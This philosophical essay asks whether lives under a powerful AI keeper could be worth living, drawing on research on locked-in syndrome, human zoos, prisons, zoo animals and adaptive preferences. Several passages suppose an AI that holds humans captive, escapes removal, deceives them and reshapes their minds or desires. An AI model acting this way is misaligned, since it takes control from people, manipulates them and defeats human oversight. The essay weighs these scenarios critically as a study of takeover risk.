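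Round-the-clock care is the condition closest to captivity, because the patient depends on someone else for everything. But in CHIBE's *What Do Hospitalized Patients Say Would Be Worse Than Death?*, Rubin warns against reading the answers literally. Most of the patients weren't in the conditions they were rating, and she asks whether most seriously ill people would really rather die than live with incontinence. She suspects a focusing effect, in which people give too much weight to one feature of a situation. People are also poor at predicting their feelings, and may adapt to conditions they once thought they couldn't stand. She still takes the answers seriously as a sign of how much patients dread losing control.

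### What people with locked-in syndrome report

Locked-in syndrome is a severe test of such predictions. The syndrome, usually caused by a stroke in the brainstem, leaves people conscious but almost completely paralysed and unable to speak. Many communicate by blinking or moving their eyes. For *A survey on self-assessed well-being* (2011), Bruno, Bernheim and colleagues sent questionnaires to 168 members of the French association for the syndrome. Ninety-one replied (54%), and 65 gave answers complete enough to analyse. Of these, 47 counted as happy and 18 as unhappy.

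Newspapers and magazines reported that most locked-in patients are happy. A post on Practical Ethics, an Oxford University blog, called this false, because the 65 patients counted were fewer than 40% of those approached and the survey couldn't reach anyone unable to communicate. The share of all 168 people approached who were happy could be as low as 28%, if everyone uncounted was unhappy, or as high as 89%, if they were all happy. The true figure is probably not near either extreme, but Bruno and colleagues think that most of the biases in their survey made patients look happier than they were. Patients who skipped the questions about well-being had more pain than those who answered them. About half of the 65 had also recovered some speech, and 70% some movement in their limbs, so the survey wasn't confined to the most severe form of the condition.

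The scale also matters, because its zero is not the same as the neutral level. Patients rated their lives from -5, the worst period they had ever known, to +5, the best period before their illness, so zero is halfway between a person's own worst and best times. The researchers counted anyone at zero or above as happy. But someone whose worst time was mildly unpleasant and whose best was very good could score below zero with a life well worth living, and someone who had known only bad times could score above zero with a life not worth living.

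Four of the 59 people who answered the question about euthanasia (7%) wanted it, which was illegal in France. But 58% didn't want doctors to resuscitate them if their hearts stopped, including about half of the happy group. A person can be content with life but unwilling to go through whatever it takes to be brought back. Still, the researchers admit that the refusals make the reports of happiness harder to interpret.

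Later studies broadly agree, although they are small. For *Quality of life in patients with locked-in syndrome* (2015), Rousseau, Baumstarck and colleagues wrote to 197 members of the same French association in 2007 and received 67 replies. In 2013, 39 of the 67 replied again. Among the 30 people who rated their lives both times, ratings improved for 11, were stable for 10 and worsened for 9. Patients who relied on a yes-no code rated their lives lower than those who didn't. Because this study drew on the same association as the earlier one, it is not a fully independent check on the earlier results.

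Kuzma-Kozakiewicz, Andersen and colleagues (2019), in *An observational study on quality of life and preferences to sustain life*, contacted the caregivers of 103 Polish patients whom motor neurone disease had left locked in. They heard back from 25 and interviewed 19 patients, mostly through eye-tracking or blinking. Eleven rated their lives above zero on the same scale and eight below it. Seventeen said they would choose their breathing and feeding treatments again, and two had a clinically significant wish to die sooner.

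Polish law gave these patients no way to have an invasive ventilator switched off, which makes them a little like captives whose keeper won't let them die. Doctors had put twelve of them on such ventilators in emergencies, sometimes without telling them beforehand. These twelve were no more depressed or eager to die than the patients who had planned the treatment. With so few people, the study could easily have missed a difference, but it suggests that people can come to value a life that began with somebody else's decision about their bodies.

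### Errors from outside and inside

The Polish caregivers thought the patients were more depressed than the patients said they were, even though nearly all the caregivers were partners or close relatives who lived with them. Yoshiki, Morimoto and Urayama (2023) reviewed the wider literature in *Understanding the Psychological Well-being of Patients With Locked-in Syndrome* and likewise found that patients' lives were going better than relatives and caregivers assumed.

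The focusing effect explains part of this. Healthy people who imagine having locked-in syndrome think about the paralysis, and free people who imagine living in the zoo think about the confinement. They give little thought to the rest of daily life, which may include listening to music or arguing with a neighbour. Outsiders also tend to picture the first weeks and forget that people adapt. In the French survey, patients who had been locked in for longer were more likely to be happy.

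Another possible explanation for that last finding is that the unhappy patients had died. They might have had more complications or been treated less vigorously. A zoo could produce the same pattern. If the captives who couldn't bear it died in the first few years, a visitor who interviewed the survivors after twenty years would find them contented and might conclude that people in general can tolerate captivity.

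The French patients may also have wanted to appear cheerful, because they filled in their questionnaires with the help of a carer they depended on. Suffering can go unreported even when help is available. In the *French Survey on Pain Perception and Management in Patients with Locked-In Syndrome*, 25 of 51 patients said they had pain, and most of those 25 didn't tell clinical staff. Captives who had to describe their feelings to their keeper would have stronger reasons to hide them.

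Even an honest report may reflect lower expectations. Rousseau and colleagues describe several ways in which illness can change how people rate their lives. A patient may come to care more about conversation and less about walking. If she then gets plenty of conversation, her life has arguably improved. Or she may start to call a day "good" that she would once have called "bearable", in which case only her rating has improved. Both changes raise her score on a questionnaire, and the second is close to what philosophers call an adaptive preference.

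The French and Polish patients could compare their lives with years in which they had walked and talked, and many still rated the present favourably. A person born in the zoo would have to choose the best period of her life from her years in captivity. She might truthfully rate herself at +5, but that rating would mean only that her life was as good as her keeper had ever allowed it to be.

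## What has captivity done to people and animals?

From the 1870s until well into the twentieth century, showmen, zoos and museums kept Africans, Inuit and others on display for paying crowds in Europe and North America. No AI has held humans captive, so these exhibitions, along with prisons and animal zoos, are the closest observed cases to captive survival.

### People on display

In September 1906 the Bronx Zoo in New York put Ota Benga, a Mbuti man of about 23 from the Congo, on show in its Monkey House. Samuel Phillips Verner, an American who collected people and animals for exhibitions, had bought him from slave traders and brought him to the 1904 world's fair in St Louis. By most accounts, colonial soldiers had already killed Benga's wife and children. At the zoo he shared a cage with an orangutan while on show, though he could walk around the grounds before and after.

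Black ministers in the city protested within days. James Gordon, who ran an orphanage in Brooklyn, said that his people had enough to bear without the zoo exhibiting one of them among apes, and that they deserved to be considered human beings with souls. The ministers also objected because they thought the exhibit promoted Darwin's theory. Both complaints were about the exhibit itself, so a bigger cage or better meals would not have resolved them.

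The zoo then let Benga roam the park during the day, and crowds chased him, jeering, poking him and tripping him up. By the end of the month he had moved to Gordon's orphanage. He later went to Lynchburg, Virginia, where he lived with the family of Gregory Hayes, a former president of the Virginia Seminary. He studied at the seminary and worked in a tobacco factory. He hoped to return to Africa, but the First World War cut off passenger shipping. He died by suicide in March 1916.

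Nobody can now say how much the zoo contributed to his death, compared with the killing of his family long before or the loss, much closer to his death, of any prospect of going home. He spent only a few weeks in the zoo and lived for almost ten years afterwards.

Abraham Ulrikab was a 35-year-old Inuk from Hebron, a Moravian mission in Labrador, who could read, write and play the violin. In 1880 he, his wife Ulrike, their two small daughters and four other Inuit agreed to tour Europe for Carl Hagenbeck, a Hamburg animal dealer who also ran ethnographic shows. Abraham wanted to pay off debts and was curious about Europe. His diary survives in a German translation. In Berlin, visitors pushed into the group's enclosure until he drove them out with a whip and a harpoon. He complained of the noise and recorded that Johan Adrian Jacobsen, who had recruited the group, beat one of the young men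 with a dog whip. Above all, he wanted to see his relatives again.

Nobody had vaccinated the group against smallpox before the tour, and all eight died of it between December 1880 and January 1881. Abraham's daughter Sara was dying in a hospital in Krefeld when her parents had to leave for Paris with the show.

Abraham had a contract, earned wages and expected to sail home the next year. He was captive mainly because he depended on his employers for passage across the ocean. The diary describes the staring crowds as one hardship among several, and the smallpox resulted from a failure of care that could also have killed people who were not on display.

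Some people made a living from similar displays. Esther Eneutseak, another Inuk from Labrador, came to the Chicago world's fair with her parents as a teenager in 1892, and later performed in "Inuit villages" at fairs and circuses and in films with her daughter. Her career suggests that being looked at is much easier to bear for someone who has some control over the terms, though it doesn't show that every fair treated its performers well. The crowds in the Bronx harmed Benga because he couldn't send them away or change what they thought he was.

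### Prison and solitary confinement

Prisons hold far more people than the exhibitions ever did, and officials record the deaths. In *Worldwide incidence of suicides in prison* (2024), Mundt, Cifuentes-Gramajo and colleagues counted 29,711 suicides in reports from 82 jurisdictions for 2000 to 2021. These occurred over 91.2 million person-years of imprisonment, a rate of about 33 suicides a year for every 100,000 prisoners. After adjusting for age, they found that male prisoners were typically 1.9 to 6 times as likely to kill themselves as men outside, and female prisoners 10.4 to 32.4 times as likely as women outside.

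Prison suicide rates vary widely between countries. *Suicide in prisons* (Fazel, Ramesh and Hawton, 2017) compared 24 high-income countries for 2011 to 2014. The United States had 23 suicides a year per 100,000 prisoners, France had 176 and Norway had 180. The Norwegian figure is based on only 26 deaths, but even the bottom of its margin of error, 98, is more than four times the American rate. The suicide rate therefore seems a poor measure of how bad it is to be in prison, since hardly anyone believes that American prisons are about eight times better than Norwegian ones.

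Fazel and his co-authors suggest that countries with few prisoners mostly lock up people who have committed serious violent crimes or who have high rates of mental illness, and both groups are at greater risk of suicide wherever they are. In countries that imprison many people, these groups make up a smaller share of prisoners. The researchers also tested overcrowding, the number of prisoners per officer, daily spending and average length of imprisonment, and found no significant association with suicide. With only about twenty countries to compare, they could easily have missed a moderate effect. Still, the comparison gives little support to using a country's prison suicide rate as a measure of how miserable its prisoners are.

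The timing of the deaths is more informative. In the United States, local jails mostly hold people awaiting trial or serving short sentences, and Fazel and colleagues found 45 suicides per 100,000 prisoners in jails, compared with 16 in state prisons and 11 in federal ones. *The Recent Rise of Suicide Mortality in the United States* describes the usual explanation, the "shock of confinement", in which a person may quickly lose a job, a home and a family's support. The same review reports that the rate in jails fell from roughly 130 per 100,000 in 1983 to 47 in 2002, and suggests that compulsory prevention programmes and better living conditions were largely responsible. The people in jails were still captives in 2002, so their treatment seems to have made a large difference.

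Solitary confinement is the part of prison life with the clearest link to self-harm. *Solitary confinement and risk of self-harm among jail inmates* (Kaba, Lewis and colleagues, 2014) analyzed medical records from 244,699 incarcerations in New York City's jails between January 2010 and January 2013. Prisoners harmed themselves in 1,303 of these, or about 0.5%, for a total of 2,182 acts. Only 7.3% of admissions included any time in solitary, but they accounted for 53.3% of the acts. *Association between mental illness and disciplinary confinement*, a 2025 systematic review, cites the same research as showing that prisoners who had been in solitary had about ten times higher odds of self-harm.

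Part of the link between solitary and self-harm probably exists because jails send disturbed and disruptive people to solitary in the first place. In New York, self-harm could also get a prisoner moved from solitary to a therapeutic unit, which gave some prisoners a reason to injure themselves, though their willingness to do so is also evidence of how bad solitary was. The city's ban on solitary for adolescents in February 2015 allowed a better test. *Assessing the Association of Solitary Confinement Ban With Adolescent Self-Harm* (Silverman, Solimo and colleagues, 2022) compared 2,503 adolescent incarcerations before the ban with 2,535 afterwards and found less self-harm after the ban. Other things in the jails may have changed at the same time, but together the two studies make it likely that isolation itself does harm.

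### Zoo animals

Animals can't tell us how they feel. So zoologists judge their welfare by how long they live, how well they breed and how they behave, though these measures often give conflicting results.

Most mammals live longer in zoos than in the wild. Tidière, Gaillard and colleagues (2016) compared zoo and wild populations of 59 species in *Comparative analyses of longevity and senescence reveal variable survival benefits*, and found that 84% of the species lived longer in zoos. They measured longevity as the age by which 90% of the animals that reached their first birthday had died. Species that breed fast and die young in the wild gained the most, because zoos protect them from predators, hunger and disease. Slow-living species, which have few young and low death rates, gained less, and some lived slightly shorter lives in zoos. Humans are among the slowest-living mammals, so they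 would gain little from a keeper who offered only the usual benefits of a zoo.

Elephants are the best-known exception. In *Compromised Survivorship in Zoo Elephants*, Clubb, Rowcliffe and colleagues (2008) used records of more than 4,500 elephants to compare females in European zoos with protected populations in Africa and Asia:

| Females | In zoos | Comparison population |
|---|---|---|
| African elephants | 16.9 years (zoo-born) | 56.0 years in Amboseli National Park, Kenya, or 35.9 if deaths caused by people count |
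| Asian elephants | 18.9 years (zoo-born) | 41.7 years in the Burmese timber industry (captive-born) |

The figures are median lifespans, excluding premature births and stillbirths. The Asian comparison is more instructive because the Burmese elephants were also captive. They belonged to a timber company and hauled logs, yet they lived more than twice as long as zoo elephants, so captivity itself can't explain the gap. Clubb and colleagues thought stress, obesity or both were the likely causes. Moving an Asian elephant between zoos raised its risk of death for four years, and weaker evidence suggested that calves taken early from their mothers tended to die younger. Survival among African adults in zoos had improved in recent years, but in 2005 their risk of death was still 2.8 times the risk of natural death among Amboseli females.

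*Captivity effects on wide-ranging carnivores* (Clubb and Mason, 2003) found that carnivore species that range widely in the wild paced the most in captivity and lost the largest share of their young. The data covered 35 species and more than 500 zoos, according to Deseret News' *Zoo life especially hard on animals that roam widely* (2003). Polar bears did worst, spending 25% of their time pacing and losing 65% of their infants, in enclosures about a millionth the size of their natural range.

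*Survival improvements of marine mammals in zoological institutions mirror historical advances* (2023) reports that females of four species, including polar bears, now have life expectancies 1.65 to 3.55 times as long in zoos as in the wild. An animal can evidently live a long time even if it spends a quarter of that time pacing. If an AI keeper cited its humans' long lives as proof that it was looking after them, it would be reasonable to ask how they spent their time.

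Animals can live longer in captivity without being healthier. *Lifestyle change accelerates epigenetic ageing in King penguins* (Cristofari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) found that male king penguins lived to a median of 20.7 years in zoos, compared with 13.5 in the wild. The researchers also used blood samples from 64 living males to estimate each bird's biological age from chemical marks on its DNA that change as it gets older. Zoo birds were biologically 2.6 to 6.5 years older than wild birds of the same age, a gap the researchers compare to that between human smokers and non-smokers. Zoo penguins eat regularly, move little and have no predators. These conditions apparently age their bodies faster while letting frail birds survive that would have died at sea.

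Recent studies have also examined how visitors affect captive animals. *Behavior of wild tigers in captivity at the Central Zoo, Nepal* (2026) reports that tigers paced more and were more alert when there were many visitors, and rested more when there were few. Their cages were the same size on busy and quiet days, so this is a rare case where one can separate the effect of display from that of confinement. The effect is not consistent across species, however. Kruse and Flint (2026), in *A Scoping Review*, examined 31 publications on noise from people in zoos, and only 13 reported suspected harm to the animals.

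Pacing is an uncertain sign of distress. *Do stereotypies help or harm?*, a 2025 review of 99 articles, found a strong link between pacing and higher levels of the stress hormone cortisol in some studies and little or no link in others. An animal may pace because it is suffering now, because it suffered when young and kept the habit, or because pacing calms it. A tiger lying still isn't necessarily content either, since it may be resting or may have nothing to do.

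### What does the damage

Much of the harm in these cases comes from specific practices that a different keeper could avoid. The evidence is strongest for isolation, and comes from the New York jails. Separation from kin appears in almost every case, including Abraham's diary, the elephant calves, and American prisons, where *Public Health and Prisons* links self-harm and suicide to the absence of family visits as well as to overcrowding and victimisation. An AI that let people live together in families would avoid both isolation and separation. But if it traded individuals between preserves to keep their genes mixed, as zoos do with animals, it would again separate people from their kin.

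Boredom and loss of control are harder to separate, and the carnivores offer the best clue to how they work. Twenty years after the original finding, Bandeli, Mellor and colleagues (2023) retested it on newer data in *The welfare problems of wide-ranging Carnivora reflect naturally itinerant lifestyles*. Species with large ranges still paced more, but range size explained only about 18% of the variation between species and no longer predicted deaths among the young. The team then looked for the aspect of wide ranging that causes the trouble. The distance an animal walks each day made no difference. How itinerant the animal is mattered most, meaning how little of its yearly travelling it does in any one day. A red fox covers much of its territory every day, whereas a polar bear uses one part of a vast range for a while, then moves to another.

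That result counts against the obvious explanation, that the bears need exercise. Bandeli and colleagues think that itinerant animals are built for exploring and deciding where to go next, and that zoos should give them more novelty, harder problems and more control. They inferred this from species averages and did not test the effect of giving bears more choices. But it fits the Burmese elephants, which typically spent their nights foraging in the forest, and it fits research on prisoners. *Characteristics of persons who died by suicide in prison in France* cites earlier research linking suicide to prisons with less purposeful activity and to being alone in a cell. If this explanation is right, a human preserve the size of Australia could still harm its inhabitants if their decisions affected nothing in it.

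The animal studies provide no evidence about contempt, because contempt needs a person on each side. The ministers who defended Benga saw contempt as the main wrong. An even starker example began in 1897, when the explorer Robert Peary brought six Inuit from Greenland to New York, where the American Museum of Natural History studied them. Most of them soon died of tuberculosis. The museum staged a burial to convince Minik, a boy of about seven, that his father had been buried, and then exhibited the father's skeleton. The deception and the exhibit did not make Minik's food or lodging any worse. An AI that found humans interesting could treat them the same way without disliking them, and it could probably deceive them much more convincingly.

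None of this evidence applies directly to a human zoo. Prisoners remember being free and know they are being punished, and many arrive with mental illness or addictions. People born in a preserve would have no memory of freedom and might not know that anyone had decided their fate. But unlike animals, they could learn what had been done to their ancestors and be angry about it. Animals also have different needs from humans, and the longevity studies mostly describe zoos as they were decades ago, because researchers have to wait for long-lived animals to die.

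How the keeper would behave is even more uncertain. A powerful AI could cure smallpox, relieve boredom and give every captive a comfortable home. It could also provide less than a bad zoo does. If nobody could remove it, it would have no inspectors. Human zookeepers answer to laws, inspectors and the public, and still often fall short. *Up to Standard?* (2026), an analysis of British zoo inspections, cites an earlier study in which 76% of the zoos inspected between 2005 and 2008 did not meet every animal welfare requirement.

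Better data of the same kind wouldn't show where the neutral level is. To find that level, one would want to know what captives themselves prefer.

### What captives' choices show

Some prisoners have said that they would rather die. In 1977 Utah executed Gary Gilmore, who had refused to appeal. He was the first person executed in the United States after the Supreme Court allowed executions to resume. About one in ten of the people executed there since then have also given up appeals they could have pursued. In 2007, about 310 Italian prisoners serving life sentences signed a public letter asking the president to bring back the death penalty for them, saying they were tired of dying a little every day.

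Neither of these is quite a choice between captivity and death. An American on death row who gives up his appeals may expect to lose them anyway, so he may only be hastening an execution he can't escape. Many who gave up their appeals had a history of serious mental illness, and death row often means years alone in a cell. The Italians knew their request wouldn't be granted, and signing a protest doesn't amount to consenting to be killed. About nine in ten of the Americans who were executed had not given up their appeals, and most Italian prisoners with life sentences didn't sign.

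Most captives go on living. In figures that Mundt and colleagues collected, about 99.97% of prisoners get through an average year without killing themselves. Perhaps nearly all of them find their lives worth continuing, but their survival is weak evidence of that, because most would probably be alive even if they didn't. Guards watch them and take away the means of suicide, some prisoners think suicide is a sin, and fear of dying and family ties hold others back.

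We can learn little from survival alone about whether a captive's life is worth continuing. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 99.97% of captives whose lives are worth continuing get through a year without suicide, and that fear, faith, family and guards keep 99% of the others alive too. If you started out 50% confident that a particular captive's life was worth continuing, learning that she had lived through the year should raise your confidence to only about 50.2%. Watching thousands of captives would help only if you knew what share of people whose lives are not worth continuing kill themselves in such a place, and nobody has a good way to find that out.

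Most prisoners will eventually get out, which also gives them a reason to stay alive that permanent captives would lack. Suppose a man has five years left to serve, each with a welfare of -10, followed by twenty years of freedom at +20 each. His future totals -50 + 400 = 350, so he has reason to live through his sentence even though each year of it is worse than nothing. If he had to spend all twenty-five years in prison, the total would be -250. He might behave the same way for the first five years in both cases, particularly if he didn't know which one he was in. We can infer something about his whole expected future from his staying alive, but perhaps very little about his time in prison.

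Suicides are poor evidence in the other direction too. Many prisoners who kill themselves do so in their first days, when they are in shock and don't yet know what the rest of their captivity will be like. When American jails improved their care and took prevention seriously, the suicide rate fell by nearly two thirds, and presumably at least some of the people saved went on to lives they were glad to have. Ota Benga did not kill himself in the Monkey House or in the years just after it. Captives' decisions about having children might be better evidence of whether lives in captivity are worth starting, and some enslaved women refused to have them.

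## Can captives be content and still badly off?

Suppose a keeper's captives are healthy, well housed and seldom in pain. They say they are happy, and they decline the keeper's offer to let them go. If even these lives are worse than no life, the case against captive survival is very strong. If they aren't, the case has to depend on keepers who treat people badly, or on something other than welfare.

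In the hard case, captives say they are content, mean it, and have nothing to fear from saying otherwise. Frederick Douglass, who escaped from slavery in Maryland in 1838, tells in his *Narrative* (1845) of a stranger on the road who asked a slave whether his master treated him well. The slave said no. The stranger was his master, who sold him to a Georgia trader a few weeks later. Douglass thought such risks explained why slaves nearly always said they were contented.

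According to hedonism, captives who are content are well off. Bronsteen, Leiter and colleagues explain in *The Folk Theory of Well-Being* that most desire theorists count only the desires a person would have if she knew the facts. Someone who drinks liquid soap because she thinks it is lemonade gets what she wants but is no better off for it. On this view, the same is true of a captive who stays because she wrongly believes the air outside is poisonous, but a captive who would stay even if she knew the truth is doing well. An objective-list theorist would say that all the captives lack freedom, and perhaps knowledge and achievement, though they may have love and friendship.

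In a 2020 survey of philosophers that Bronsteen and colleagues cite, 53% accepted the objective list theory, 19% desire satisfaction and 13% hedonism. Other people seem to put more weight on feelings. Bronsteen and colleagues asked 1,128 participants to rate how well a person's life was going for her, from 1 ("not well at all") to 7 ("very well"). Happy people who lacked the life they wanted averaged 5.57, and unhappy people who had exactly the life they wanted averaged 3.71. Happy people who had achieved little also scored higher than unhappy people who had achieved a lot (5.02 against 3.89). But the objective good in the study was professional success, so it is weak evidence about freedom, and participants could not rate a life as worse than nothing.

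In ordinary speech, someone can be content without being well off. Kneer and Haybron (2024), in *Happiness and well-being*, found that about two thirds of participants ignored outside circumstances entirely when they judged whether someone was "happy". Circumstances made more difference to whether the person was "doing well" or had a "good life", although state of mind still mattered far more. One example was a cheerful man whose family and friends secretly despised him.

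### The experience machine

The best-known argument that experience isn't all that matters comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he imagined a machine that could give you any experience you liked by stimulating your brain. You would believe you were writing a great novel or making a friend while you floated in a tank. If only experience mattered, you should plug in for life. Nozick expected most people to refuse. He thought we want to do things and not just feel as if we were, to be a certain kind of person, and to be in touch with a reality that nobody designed for us.

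The refusals don't prove that reality is good for us, since people can want things that do them no good. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, the argument works better as an inference to the best explanation, namely that people refuse because reality actually makes their lives better. Experimenters have therefore looked for other explanations.

One is status quo bias, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are. Felipe De Brigard tested it in 2010 by asking students to imagine that they were already in a machine and could leave. Some were told that their real life was in a maximum-security prison, and others that they were really multimillionaires in Monaco. Half of the Monaco group chose to stay in the machine. De Brigard had only about 24 students for each version, and Rowland (2017) points out in *Our Intuitions about the Experience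 Machine* that the bias was still present, but now favoured staying in the machine because that was the status quo.

In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) tried to remove status quo bias from the test. His participants advised a stranger called Boris, who had spent half his life in a machine and half in reality without noticing the switches. Nearly all of Boris's best experiences had come from the machine. He had to choose one or the other for good, and he would forget having chosen. Rowland repeated the test but made the two lives equally pleasant. In *There's No Place Like Home*, Weijers (2019) went back to having participants choose for themselves, and told some of them that their family and friends had already gone into separate machines.

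| Choice | Machine | Reality |
|---|---|---|
| Nozick's original (Weijers) | 16% | 84% |
| Already in the machine, with prison outside (De Brigard) | 87% | 13% |
| Already in the machine, with wealth outside (De Brigard) | 50% | 50% |
| Boris, with more pleasure in the machine (Weijers) | 54.5% | 45.5% |
| Boris, with equal pleasure (Rowland) | 10% | 90% |
| For oneself, with more pleasure in the machine (Weijers) | 42% | 58% |
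| The same, after family and friends have plugged in (Weijers) | 68% | 32% |

Status quo bias explains only part of the roughly 40-point difference between Nozick's version and Boris. Weijers attributes 16 points to removing other distractions, 12 to choosing for a stranger and 12 to neutralising the status quo. With the bias reduced, people divide almost evenly when the machine offers much more pleasure.

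Rowland's result suggests that most people do give reality some weight. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that he didn't let participants answer that the two lives were equally good. But he did ask them to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 who chose reality said it made no difference. A more serious problem is that the test doesn't measure how much reality matters. If two lives are equally pleasant, even a slight suspicion that reality is worth something is enough to decide the choice. In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) still thinks cognitive biases may explain the reluctance to plug in, and mentions people who find meaning in virtual worlds such as Second Life.

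Unlike people in the machine, captives who live with their families still have real company. This favours the zoo, because Weijers's participants were much more willing to leave reality once the people they loved had left it. Drugging captives into contentment resembles a milder case than the machine, a pill that makes people feel good without changing what they perceive. When Hindriks and Douven (2018), in *Nozick's experience machine*, replaced the machine with such a pill, the share who accepted rose from 29% to 53%.

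But all these experiments leave out the keeper. In a version from 1989, Nozick made the machine's providers "friendly and trustworthy beings from another galaxy", so nobody had to stay behind to help others. His version doesn't involve exploitation, which makes sense in a test of hedonism, but exploitation is a large part of what worries people about captivity. None of the experiments offered death as an answer, either. Rowland told participants that Boris would die if he chose neither life, but didn't ask them whether death would be best for Boris.

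### Wanting what the cage allows

A captive's choice to stay doesn't show that the enclosure is good for her. She may just prefer what she knows, as students seem to when they would rather stay in an experience machine than become multimillionaires. She may also have stopped wanting what she can't have.

The philosopher Jon Elster called this an adaptive preference in *Sour Grapes* (1983). The title comes from the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Elster contrasted the fox, who doesn't choose to change his mind, with people such as Stoics, who deliberately train themselves to want less. He also suggested a way to tell adaptation from learning. Someone who moves to the country and comes to love it has probably learned something about herself if she still loves it when she is free to return to the city. If she wants the city again as soon as she can have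 it, her preference for the country was probably adaptive.

In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Martha Nussbaum described Jayamma, a poor labourer in an Indian brick kiln who carried bricks for less than men earned, had no chance of promotion and didn't protest. Nussbaum argued that we can't tell how well such a person is doing by asking whether she is satisfied, because her circumstances have taught her what to expect. She proposed instead a list of things every person should be able to do and be, including having some control over her surroundings. Contented captives lack that control, so by her standard they are badly off in at least one respect.

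Serene Khader, in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), warned against assuming that everyone who puts up with deprivation is unable to think for herself. People often accept a bad option because the alternatives are worse. For Khader, a preference is suspect when it conflicts with basic flourishing, it formed in conditions that don't support flourishing, and the person would probably give it up after reflecting and experiencing something better. A captive who stays because the keeper has made the rest of the Earth uninhabitable isn't confused about her interests, and she would probably leave if she had anywhere to go.

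L. W. Sumner built a similar concern into his definition of welfare. In *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996), he argued that a person is well off when she is happy with her life and her happiness is authentic, meaning informed and autonomous. Her happiness is informed if she would still be happy with her life after learning the relevant facts. It is autonomous if she judges her life by her own standards, not ones produced by manipulation or by an upbringing that left her unable to question them. The theory is still subjective, because she decides how much the facts matter. Someone who discovers that a former lover was unfaithful may decide that the affair was worthless, or that she was happy and doesn't regret it.

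A keeper could easily violate both conditions, and slaveholders tried to. Douglass's master Hugh Auld stopped his wife from teaching the boy to read because he believed reading would make the boy unfit to be a slave. Douglass later noticed that better treatment never made him content but gave him time to think about escaping. He concluded that "to make a contented slave, it is necessary to make a thoughtless one", and that the slaveholder had to destroy the slave's power of reason as far as possible.

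His observation casts doubt on whether the hard case could last. People in a comfortable preserve would have time to think, and those who think about their captivity may stop being content with it. To keep them content, the keeper might have to dull their minds, control what they learn or change what they want. Slaveholders had only crude ways of doing this, but a powerful AI might do it so well that none of the captives noticed.

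### Ruth, Tomas and Ida

Three hypothetical captives are equally content but became so in different ways. Ruth was thirty when the keeper captured her. She grieved for two years, then took up gardening and made friends, and she now says her life is good. Tomas was born in the preserve and thinks it is the whole inhabited world. Ida comes from a line of people whom the keeper has bred or edited to enjoy confinement. She knows all about the outside and finds it unappealing.

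Ruth has lost the most, but her contentment is in some ways the most trustworthy. Like many patients with locked-in syndrome, she can compare her present life with a free one and still find it worth living. But suppose that before her capture she told her friends she would rather die than live as a pet. It isn't obvious which of her judgements should count.

Ronald Dworkin discussed a similar conflict in *Life's Dominion* (1993). Margo, a real patient with Alzheimer's disease, could no longer follow a novel but was plainly happy. Dworkin imagined that, while still well, she had signed a document refusing treatment that would keep her alive in that condition. He thought her doctors should honour it even though she was enjoying herself, because people care about the shape of their whole lives and not only about how each day feels. Rebecca Dresser, a legal scholar, replied that Margo had a present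 interest in continuing a life she enjoyed. Dworkin's argument might support letting Ruth die if adapting had destroyed her judgement. But Ruth can still think about what she once said, and she has changed her mind. If she understands her situation, it is hard to see why her earlier wishes should override her present ones.

Tomas never had an earlier self to consult. His case resembles *The Truman Show*, a 1998 film about a man who doesn't know that his home town is a television set and that his wife is an actor. An essay from the John Templeton Foundation describes a twin whose life seems identical but is real, and whose wife really loves him, and calls the twin's life "surely far better". Most people would probably agree. Tomas differs from the man in the film because his wife does love him and his friends are real friends. His false beliefs are about where he lives and who controls it.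 By Sumner's test, his happiness is authentic only if he would still be happy with his life after learning the truth, and nobody can find that out from Tomas without telling him.

The tests for adaptive preferences work worst for Ida. Her preference doesn't change when the keeper opens the door, so it isn't adaptive by Elster's test. She wouldn't give it up after seeing something better either, so it doesn't meet Khader's conditions. The more thoroughly a keeper shapes its captives, the less these tests detect. Sumner's autonomy condition does better, since someone with an interest in keeping Ida captive shaped her standards. But nobody chooses their own inborn tastes, and a critic could reasonably ask why it matters whether they came from a breeder or from natural selection. In AI 2027, machines engineer office creatures to approve of their makers, which raises the same difficulty in a more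 extreme form.

We can also doubt that the keeper has harmed Ida. We usually say that an act harms someone if it leaves her worse off than she would otherwise have been. Derek Parfit pointed out in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that many choices about future people also determine which people will exist, a difficulty he called the non-identity problem. If the keeper had bred for independence, other children would have been born instead of Ida, so she can't complain that breeding left her less free than she would have been without it.

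Editing an embryo is different. Suppose the keeper was going to raise a particular embryo in any case, and altered it to enjoy confinement. The unaltered child would arguably also have been Ida, but she would have lived in the same enclosure with an ordinary desire to leave. So the editing probably made her better off, at least in how she feels. The keeper made her clearly worse off only if it would otherwise have let her go free.

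Elizabeth Harman avoids the comparison by holding that an act can harm someone just by putting them in a bad state, such as pain or disease, even if they would not otherwise have existed. If unfreedom is such a state, the keeper has harmed Ida. But a child with a painful illness can still have a life well worth living, and so can Ida. Harman's account therefore supports a complaint against the keeper, but it doesn't show that Ida would have been better off never being born.

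### From missing goods to a life below zero

Ruth, Tomas and Ida all lack something good. A little arithmetic shows how far that is from a life worse than no life. Let *P* be the value of a person's pleasures minus her pains, *G* the value of everything else that is good for her, and *B* the badness of everything apart from pain that is bad for her. Then:

welfare = *P* + *G* - *B*

Suppose a free person has a *P* of 30, a *G* of 40 and a *B* of zero, giving a welfare of 70. If captivity takes away every good except pleasure, *G* falls to zero and welfare falls to 30. The missing goods can't lower it any further, so welfare falls below zero only if captivity also adds more than 30 to *B*.

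The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* describes a thought experiment in which a soul waiting to be born can choose between eighty years as a fulfilled human and a life of any length as an oyster that feels only faint pleasure. Many people would choose the human life however long the oyster lived. The oyster lacks knowledge, friendship, freedom and almost everything else on an objective list of goods, but it doesn't follow that it would be better off not existing.

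Someone who thinks contented captivity is worse than nothing can answer that a keeper takes freedom from a captive, while an oyster merely lacks it. Many goods have an opposite that is worse than their absence. Hatred, the opposite of friendship, is worse than solitude, and false belief, the opposite of knowledge, is often worse than ignorance. On this view the opposite of freedom is domination, or living under somebody else's power, and it is bad even for a person who doesn't mind it. The idea is plausible, though philosophers have written much more about what makes a life good than about what makes it bad, so there is no settled list of bads to check it against. It also explains why Ida's contentment is so disturbing, since the keeper controls what she wants as well as where she lives.

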